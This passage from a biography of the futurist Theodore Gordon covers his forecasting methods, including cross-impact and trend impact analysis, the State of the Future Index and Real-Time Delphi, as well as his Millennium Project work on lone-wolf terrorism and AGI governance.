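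Other researchers dealt with contradictions differently. In the French method SMIC, from 1974, experts estimate the probability of each event both with and without every other event, and analysts then find the consistent set of probabilities closest to those estimates. Cross-Impact Balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, doesn't use probabilities. As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts score how far each development promotes or inhibits the others, then look for stable combinations. This avoids the contradictions but provides no estimate of how likely anything is.

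Every version that compares all pairs of events takes a lot of work, since ten events require 90 judgements and 40 require 1,560. Gordon joked that the experts might fall asleep before finishing. The matrix also leaves out effects that occur only when three or more events combine. Gordon admitted that nobody had shown that people are better at judging how events affect each other than at judging the events themselves. If they aren't, the calculation adds detail but not accuracy, and the method is mainly useful for making people think about causes.

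### Starting The Futures Group

Gordon left the Institute in 1971 to start The Futures Group. His biographers don't say why, but any of three reasons could have been enough. The Institute had just moved its headquarters across the country, soon after he had brought his family east. It was also struggling to establish itself, and companies were an obvious market for forecasts.

Cleghorn says the firm started in a town house in Dupont Circle, Washington. Rejeski and Olson place it in Connecticut, and its reports from the 1970s give an address in Glastonbury, near Hartford. It probably had offices in both places from fairly early on.

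Glenn calls The Futures Group the first for-profit futurist think tank. Businesses had been selling economic forecasts since the early 1900s, so it was at best the first among firms that called their work futures research.

Clients paid for forecasts of technology and markets, and for advice on strategy when the outlook was very uncertain. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Memorial Board* credits Gordon with running hundreds of studies for clients including General Electric, Motorola, Ford, Ryder Truck Rental and the American Council of Life Insurance. He helped design ways for the US Environmental Protection Agency to spot problems early. Large companies also bought forecasts of their employees' health care costs.

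The firm also worked on developing countries. In 1975 John Stover, one of Gordon's colleagues, simulated Uruguay's economy by combining cross-impact analysis with system dynamics, a way of modelling how stocks and flows affect each other over time. International development eventually became the firm's main business.

It is unclear how large the company grew under Gordon. After 20 years, he handed it over to Robert Smith. In 2015 the company merged with GRM International to form Palladium, which now forecasts health costs for programmes such as PEPFAR, the American effort to fight HIV abroad.

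### Trend impact analysis

Corporate clients usually wanted to forecast a quantity, such as next decade's sales, rather than whether an event would happen. The usual method is to fit a curve to past figures and extend it. *Statistical Modeling*, a chapter in a handbook of futures methods, calls the result a "surprise-free" forecast because it assumes that the past contains all the information needed and that the forces behind the trend won't change. Trend impact analysis, which Gordon developed at The Futures Group in the 1970s, starts with that curve and adjusts it for future events that could change the trend.

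Experts list events that could change the trend. For each event, they estimate its probability, how long the trend would take to respond, when the effect would peak and how large it would be, and how much of it would last. A computer then combines these estimates with the baseline and calculates an average and a range.

Take an invented truck-rental company with 100,000 rentals a year, growing by 5,000 a year. There is a 40 per cent chance that a new railway opens in year 4. Nothing would change for two years, and then rentals would drop steadily to 20 per cent below the baseline by year 10. There is also a 25 per cent chance that a rival closes in year 6, which would lift rentals to 10 per cent above the baseline from year 8. If the two events are independent and their effects simply add up, the forecast looks like this:

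| Thousands of rentals | Chance | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event (baseline) | 45% | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Railway only | 30% | 130 | 126 | 120 |
| Rival closes only | 15% | 130 | 154 | 165 |
| Both | 10% | 130 | 140 | 135 |
| Weighted average | | 130 | 138 | 142 |

The middle half of the outcomes in year 10 runs from 120,000 to 150,000. The range is more useful here than the average of 142,000, which matches none of the four outcomes. A company that bought trucks for the average would have too many if the railway opened and too few if it didn't. In a real study the events could happen in any year, so the computer would also draw their dates at random and repeat the calculation many times.

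The forecast depends almost entirely on judgement. Raising the railway's chance from 40 to 80 per cent would lower the average for year 10 by another 12,000 rentals, and there is no way to tell from past figures which estimate is better. An event that nobody lists has no effect on the forecast. Even the baseline is partly a choice, because a curve that levels off and one that keeps rising can fit the same past figures equally well.

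Mullins, in *Retrospective Analysis of Longterm Forecasts*, checked 423 old forecasts and found that those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. This supports Gordon's decision to start from a trend, but it raises the possibility that the experts' corrections make the forecast worse. The finding is about broad types of forecast, so it doesn't show whether this happens in trend impact analysis. A fair test would compare both the baseline and the corrected forecast with the actual outcome.

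### The state of the field, longer lives and chaos

By the early 1970s Gordon was well known among futurists. Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, reprinted Gordon's essay "The Current Methods of Futures Research" in *The Futurists* (1972), an anthology that also included work by Margaret Mead, Herman Kahn and Arthur C. Clarke.

Gordon argued in "Future of Futurists", a note he published in 1971, that the field needed not only methodologists but also theoreticians "searching for the paradigms of the future", who would be to the methodologists what basic scientists are to applied ones. Joseph Voros, an Australian futurist who quotes the note in The Millennium Project's collection of tributes, credits it with turning him towards theory. Gordon's criticism applied to his own work, since he and Hayward had used a convenient curve to estimate how one event changes the chances of another,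 without a theory to support it.

Around 1980, Gordon produced the book *Life-Extending Technologies* with Herbert Gerjuoy and Mark Anderson. It is a technology assessment, a study of a technology's likely effects on society. Gordon later sat on the board of Apollo BioPharmaceutics, a start-up working on anti-ageing drugs.

His work on chaos raised a more basic difficulty for forecasters. He and David Greenspan published "Chaos and Fractals" in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1988, and followed it with a paper on managing chaotic systems in 1994. A chaotic system follows a fixed rule, but tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. In a standard example, the next value of x is 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, x is about 0.04 if it started at 0.300, but about 0.62 if it started at 0.301.

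Even a forecaster who knew this rule perfectly would be badly wrong ten steps later if they had measured the starting point with an error of a third of one per cent. If parts of the economy behave like this, fitting a better curve to past data won't help much with long-range forecasts. It is hard to tell whether they do, because economic records are short and full of random noise, which can look much like chaos.

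Nadezhda Gaponenko, a colleague at the Millennium Project, remembers Gordon as one of the first to bring these ideas into futures research. The 1988 paper supports her recollection, although Rejeski and Olson credit the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico with the work on complexity. Gaponenko and Gordon later drafted a proposal to the National Science Foundation for a joint project with that institute. Gordon (2003) was still interested when he gave *Frontiers of the Future*, a talk to the US National Intelligence Council, in which he listed the "analysis of systems near chaos" among the methods still to be developed.

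## The Millennium Project and the later work

In 1988, while still running The Futures Group, Gordon was looking for an institution to lead a worldwide study of the future that would finish in 2000. According to Glenn, Gordon and his firm asked him to bring in the United Nations University, a UN research body. Glenn agreed, but he thought the world needed a permanent system for futures research more than another study. The university was reluctant to deal with a for-profit company, so Glenn also recruited the Smithsonian Institution as a counterweight.

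A feasibility study followed from 1992 to 1995, involving more than 200 people from about 50 countries. According to The Millennium Project's own history, the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for a search for futurists and a trial survey, the UN Development Programme paid for reports on Africa, and UNESCO paid for the final report. Gordon and Glenn launched the Project in February 1996. By then they had settled on Glenn's idea, and the Project had no end date. It became an independent non-profit in 2009.

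The trial survey was a conventional Delphi on population and the environment, which Gordon later described in *The Delphi Method*, a chapter in the Project's handbook of methods. The organisers sent out 76 questionnaires. Forty-two people replied, and only 25 of them answered the second round. The panel's median forecast for world population in 2018 was 8.0 billion, with a quartile range of 7.0 to 8.5 billion. The actual figure was about 7.7 billion. Extending the 1992 growth rate would have given about 8.3 billion, so the panel's median was more accurate than a simple trend.

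The panel did worse on individual places. Its figures were about 11 million too high for Mexico City and about 20 million too high for Iran, and they were too low for India and Africa. The world total came out well partly because these errors cancelled.

### Nodes, reports and a handbook

The Project works through what it calls Nodes, groups of people and institutions that mostly cover one country each. Nodes suggest topics, find local experts for surveys, translate questionnaires and hold interviews. Gordon counted 19 in 2003, and the Project reported 56 in 2015 and 72 by 2026.

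This gives the Project access to people a small office in Washington would be unlikely to find. But Nodes tend to recruit people they know, and people who already think futures research is worthwhile are more likely to take part. Gordon warned in his Delphi chapter that asking experts to recommend other experts can produce cliques, and he suggested checking the nominees against a list of the skills the study needs.

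Gordon was mainly responsible for methods. With Glenn, he also wrote and edited the Project's main publications. The *State of the Future* reports review 15 "global challenges", such as clean water, organised crime and the status of women, and had reached twenty editions by the Project's thirtieth anniversary, according to The Millennium Project (2026). The handbook *Futures Research Methodology* has been through three versions and now covers 37 methods.

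In his chapter on Delphi, Gordon made surprisingly modest claims for the method he had helped to make famous. He cited Fred Woudenberg's findings that Delphi is no more accurate than other methods, and that panels converge because of pressure on members with extreme views. A Delphi forecast, he wrote, is "no more accurate, probably, than any expert, single or composite". He thus conceded much of what Sackman had argued in 1974, but still maintained that there was no better way to collect and combine expert opinions. A review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, which he also cited, gives this claim limited support. It found no clear reason to choose other structured group methods over Delphi, but this falls short of showing that Delphi is the best of them.

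### The State of the Future Index

Gordon developed the State of the Future Index around 2000 to measure whether the outlook was getting better or worse. It combines 20 to 30 indicators, such as infant mortality, literacy and carbon emissions, into a single number.

The Project first asked its panel to suggest indicators and rate them for usefulness and availability of data. In 2001 the panel estimated the best and worst values each indicator might plausibly reach in ten years. It also gave each indicator a weight, based on how many people a change would affect, how badly, for how long, and whether the damage could be undone. Staff then collected 20 years of past data, fitted a curve and extended it for ten years. In many versions they adjusted the curves using trend impact analysis.

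Life expectancy and income come in different units, so the index converts each value to its position between the worst and best values. It then multiplies each position by the weight and adds them up:

Total = sum of weight × (value − worst) / (best − worst)

The index for any year is that year's total divided by the total for a reference year, so the reference year always scores 1.

Gordon, Hughes and colleagues (2010), in *Producing state of the future indexes using the international futures model*, give an example with two indicators. Life expectancy ranges from a worst value of 75 years to a best value of 83 and has a weight of 0.8. Income per person ranges from $7,000 to $10,000 and has a weight of 0.9. In 2005 a country has a life expectancy of 77 and an income of $8,500, so its total is 0.8 × 2/8 + 0.9 × 1,500/3,000, or 0.65. By 2020 it should reach 80 years and $9,000, for a total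 of 1.10. The index for 2020 is 1.10/0.65, or 1.69, an apparent improvement of 69 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of end points. If the worst life expectancy were 65 instead of 75, the country would improve by only 29 per cent with the same data and weights.

For the 2010 paper, Gordon worked with Barry Hughes's group at the University of Denver, whose computer model covers 183 countries. They projected that between 2005 and 2020 Angola's index would rise to 1.23 and Germany's to only 1.04. Poor countries generally have higher indexes because they have more room to improve. Germany would still be better off than Angola. On a scale where 1 is the best possible, Germany's total would rise from 0.64 to 0.67, while Angola's would rise from 0.41 to 0.50.

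Some of the forecasts were badly wrong. The model projected that by 2020 Yemen would improve by 10 per cent and Venezuela by 7 per cent. Instead Yemen had a civil war and Venezuela's economy collapsed. The Denver version could not allow for such events because it left out trend impact analysis, which Gordon and his colleagues wanted to add. Adding it would have helped only if the experts had foreseen the war and the collapse.

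Missing data is another weakness. When the Project checked World Bank figures for 30 countries and 24 indicators, only 57 per cent of the data points existed. Staff estimated the rest using fitted curves, values from neighbouring years and the records of similar countries.

The main objection to the index is that a single number hides value judgements. In the 2010 version, research spending has a weight of 8.63 and infant mortality 7.01. Many people would reverse that order, but the final number doesn't show that such a choice was made. The index counts slower population growth as an improvement everywhere, although South Korea worries that its population is growing too slowly. Because the index adds all its variables together, a rise in internet users can also offset a loss of forest.

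As printed in the paper's appendix, the formula scores corruption and population growth in reverse, so that the most corrupt government gets full marks. This may be only a misprint, but such an error would be hard to detect from the single number the formula produces.

The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* accepts most of this. It acknowledges "many subjective decisions" and warns readers not to mistake the graph's precision for accuracy. Gordon's group had two partial remedies. Countries could choose their own indicators, though they could then no longer be compared with others, and in 2007 the Project tried splitting the index into parts such as health, wealth and security. The current version has 29 indicators and runs to 2035. The outlook is visibly worse than in the version before the Covid-19 pandemic, though the Project still finds progress in more areas than decline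 or stagnation.

The index is probably most useful for comparing policies. An analyst can calculate it with and without a policy and see which indicators change, including ones the policy was not meant to affect. The separate indicators matter more than the total for this purpose.

### Delphi without rounds

A conventional Delphi is slow. Gordon estimated about three weeks for each round and three to four months for a three-round study, and people drop out along the way. Kloker, Kranz and colleagues (2016) point out that early online versions kept the rounds and therefore the delays. In 2006 Gordon and Adam Pease, the head of a software company, proposed getting rid of the rounds. In *RT Delphi*, they tried out the idea on strategies against terrorism by a single deranged individual.

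In a Real-Time Delphi, a participant opens an online questionnaire and gives an answer, usually a number, with reasons. The software immediately adds the answer to the group's results. The participant sees the current average or median, the spread of answers and everyone's reasons, all without names, and can change their own answer at any time before the survey's deadline. When they return, they see their old answers beside the group's latest ones.

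Continuous feedback thus replaces the organiser's summary between rounds. Nobody has to wait for the slowest member, and someone who visits only once still contributes a full set of answers. The method does not always save much time, though. Gordon's survey on lone-wolf terrorism was open from October to December 2013, almost as long as a conventional study. Gordon acknowledged a forerunner in Murray Turoff, who had connected experts by computer in the early 1970s.

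The drawback is that participants no longer react to the same information. The first person to answer sees no other responses, while the last sees nearly all of them. If the early participants happen to agree, later ones may mistake this for the group's settled view. People who answer early and never return don't see the best objections to their answers. Steiner (2026), in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, describes newer software that lets organisers hide the results until a set number of people have answered. This addresses the worst of the problem by restoring something like a first round.

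Two early tests were favourable. In *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study*, Gordon (2007) judged that the new format gave information as rich as the old one did, but he was assessing his own invention. In *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011) made a more formal comparison, using their own real-time system. They found no significant effect of the starting conditions, the feedback or the lack of rounds on the final results, and reported that fewer people dropped out.

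This is reasonable evidence that eliminating rounds does little harm, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Neither study tested whether the forecasts came true. If conventional Delphi panels are no more accurate than a single expert, a faster version that gives the same answers isn't either.

### Lone-wolf terrorism

The Project had worried about terrorists acting alone since 2002, when one of its scenarios introduced the term SIMAD, for "single individual, massively destructive". In 2013 Gordon studied the threat with Yair Sharan, a retired Israeli colonel who helped run the Israeli Node, and Elizabeth Florescu, the Project's director of research. They wanted to know how likely such attacks were, what weapons the attackers would use, and how governments could stop them without destroying civil liberties.

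About 50 experts answered 17 questions in a Real-Time Delphi. For most questions they also rated their confidence. The Millennium Project's *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects* gives the main results:

- On average, participants expected lone wolves to carry out 25.6 per cent of terrorist attacks in 2015. Answers ranged from 3 to 65 per cent.
- The average date for a lone wolf's first use of a weapon of mass destruction was 2033.
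- Most (57.5 per cent) thought that the weapon would come from biotechnology. Computers were a distant second, at 12.8 per cent.
- The favourite methods of detection were monitoring purchases of critical materials and monitoring communications and social media.
- A majority (59 per cent) opposed withholding scientific papers that terrorists might use.

The first forecast was probably far too high, at least worldwide. More than 8,000 terrorist attacks took place in 2012, so a quarter would mean about 2,000 attacks a year by people acting alone. Organised groups were responsible for much of the violence in the worst-affected countries.

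The experts disagreed about when a lone wolf might kill 100,000 people in one attack. Roughly half expected it before 2050, and the rest expected it after 2075 or never. Those who described themselves as security experts gave much later dates or said "never". The team elsewhere gave the average as 2067, a date nobody chose, which obscures the main finding that the experts disagreed.

Participants disagreed about prevention too, with estimates of the share of massively destructive attacks that the proposed measures could stop ranging from 2 to 100 per cent. They also favoured profiling, but the warning signs, which included violent video games and having been bullied as a child, describe millions of harmless people. Even an implausibly accurate test would flag far more innocent people than attackers. If 100 people in a population of 100 million were planning an attack, and the test caught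 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 99 attackers and about a million innocent people.

In 2015, Gordon, Sharan and Florescu published a book on the study, *Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies to Address the Threat*. They argued that an arms race was developing between more destructive weapons and better means of detection, and that governments still had time to prepare. The team did not present the survey as a forecast of global terrorism, and warned that high confidence among participants did not mean high probability.

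### The study of artificial general intelligence

Gordon's last project was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Nearly sixty years earlier, he and Helmer had asked a panel when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test. The new study was mainly about how governments should manage AGI.

It had three phases. In the first, the Project collected the views of 55 AI experts and leaders on 22 questions. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, funded this phase. The Millennium Project (2023) told its planning committee that the team had interviewed about 25 of the experts and leaders and documented the views of another 30. Some of that material came from public statements, so not all 55 had answered the questions themselves.

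The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi on the rules and institutions that AGI would need. The Project's Nodes recruited politicians, diplomats, lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts. The survey was due to close on 31 December 2023, a month before Gordon died. Glenn says that Gordon was working on the analysis "to the end", and José Cordeiro, another colleague, remembers the same. The Millennium Project (2024) issued a draft report the following April, but it is unclear how much of the analysis was Gordon's.

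According to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), 335 people from 65 countries took part, and the results cover 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models for an international body. In one model, human officials would make the strategic decisions and narrow AI systems would each carry out a particular function, while national agencies kept their authority. A separate website, *Expert Panel Evaluation Results*, reports that 229 people rated the models, so about a hundred participants probably skipped that part.

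The ratings can show which proposals appealed to this panel, but not what people worldwide want or whether any of the models would work. Gordon writes in his own Delphi chapter that one panel's results do not predict the answers of a larger population, or even of another panel.

For the third phase, the Project wrote scenarios of how AGI governance might turn out. It announced five scenarios in 2025, but in February 2026 it described the study as nearly complete, with three. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, had asked Glenn to chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Another member was Mariana Todorova, a Bulgarian futurist who had written a paper with Gordon in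 2017. The Project is now pressing the United Nations to consider a dedicated system for governing AGI.

That campaign is the work of Glenn and the Project, and it is unclear whether Gordon would have supported it. He seems to have left no statement about when AGI would arrive or how governments should control it. The closest is a winning entry he wrote with Cordeiro for a Future of Life Institute competition in 2022. Cordeiro thinks Gordon did more of the work. But the competition asked for a hopeful picture of a world with AGI in 2045, so the entry doesn't show that Gordon expected such a world. Cleghorn calls him an expert on AGI, though his known contribution was designing and analysing surveys about it.

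### Last years and honours

According to Nadezhda Gaponenko's tribute, doctors diagnosed Gordon and his son with cancer in the early 2000s and gave them three months to live. Both recovered and then built an aeroplane together. Gordon was still flying light aircraft in his nineties.

Gordon died on 30 January 2024. (The 2014 date in Jin's tribute is plainly a slip, since colleagues describe working with him for years after that.) The World Future Society had given him its Ed Cornish "Futurist of the Year" award, and Shaping Tomorrow, a British forecasting company, had given him a lifetime achievement award. Glenn wrote that Gordon had contributed more to the methods of futures research than anyone else in history. Mike Jackson of Shaping Tomorrow remembered a poll from around 2012 that ranked Gordon fifth among leading futurists for his contributions to the field.
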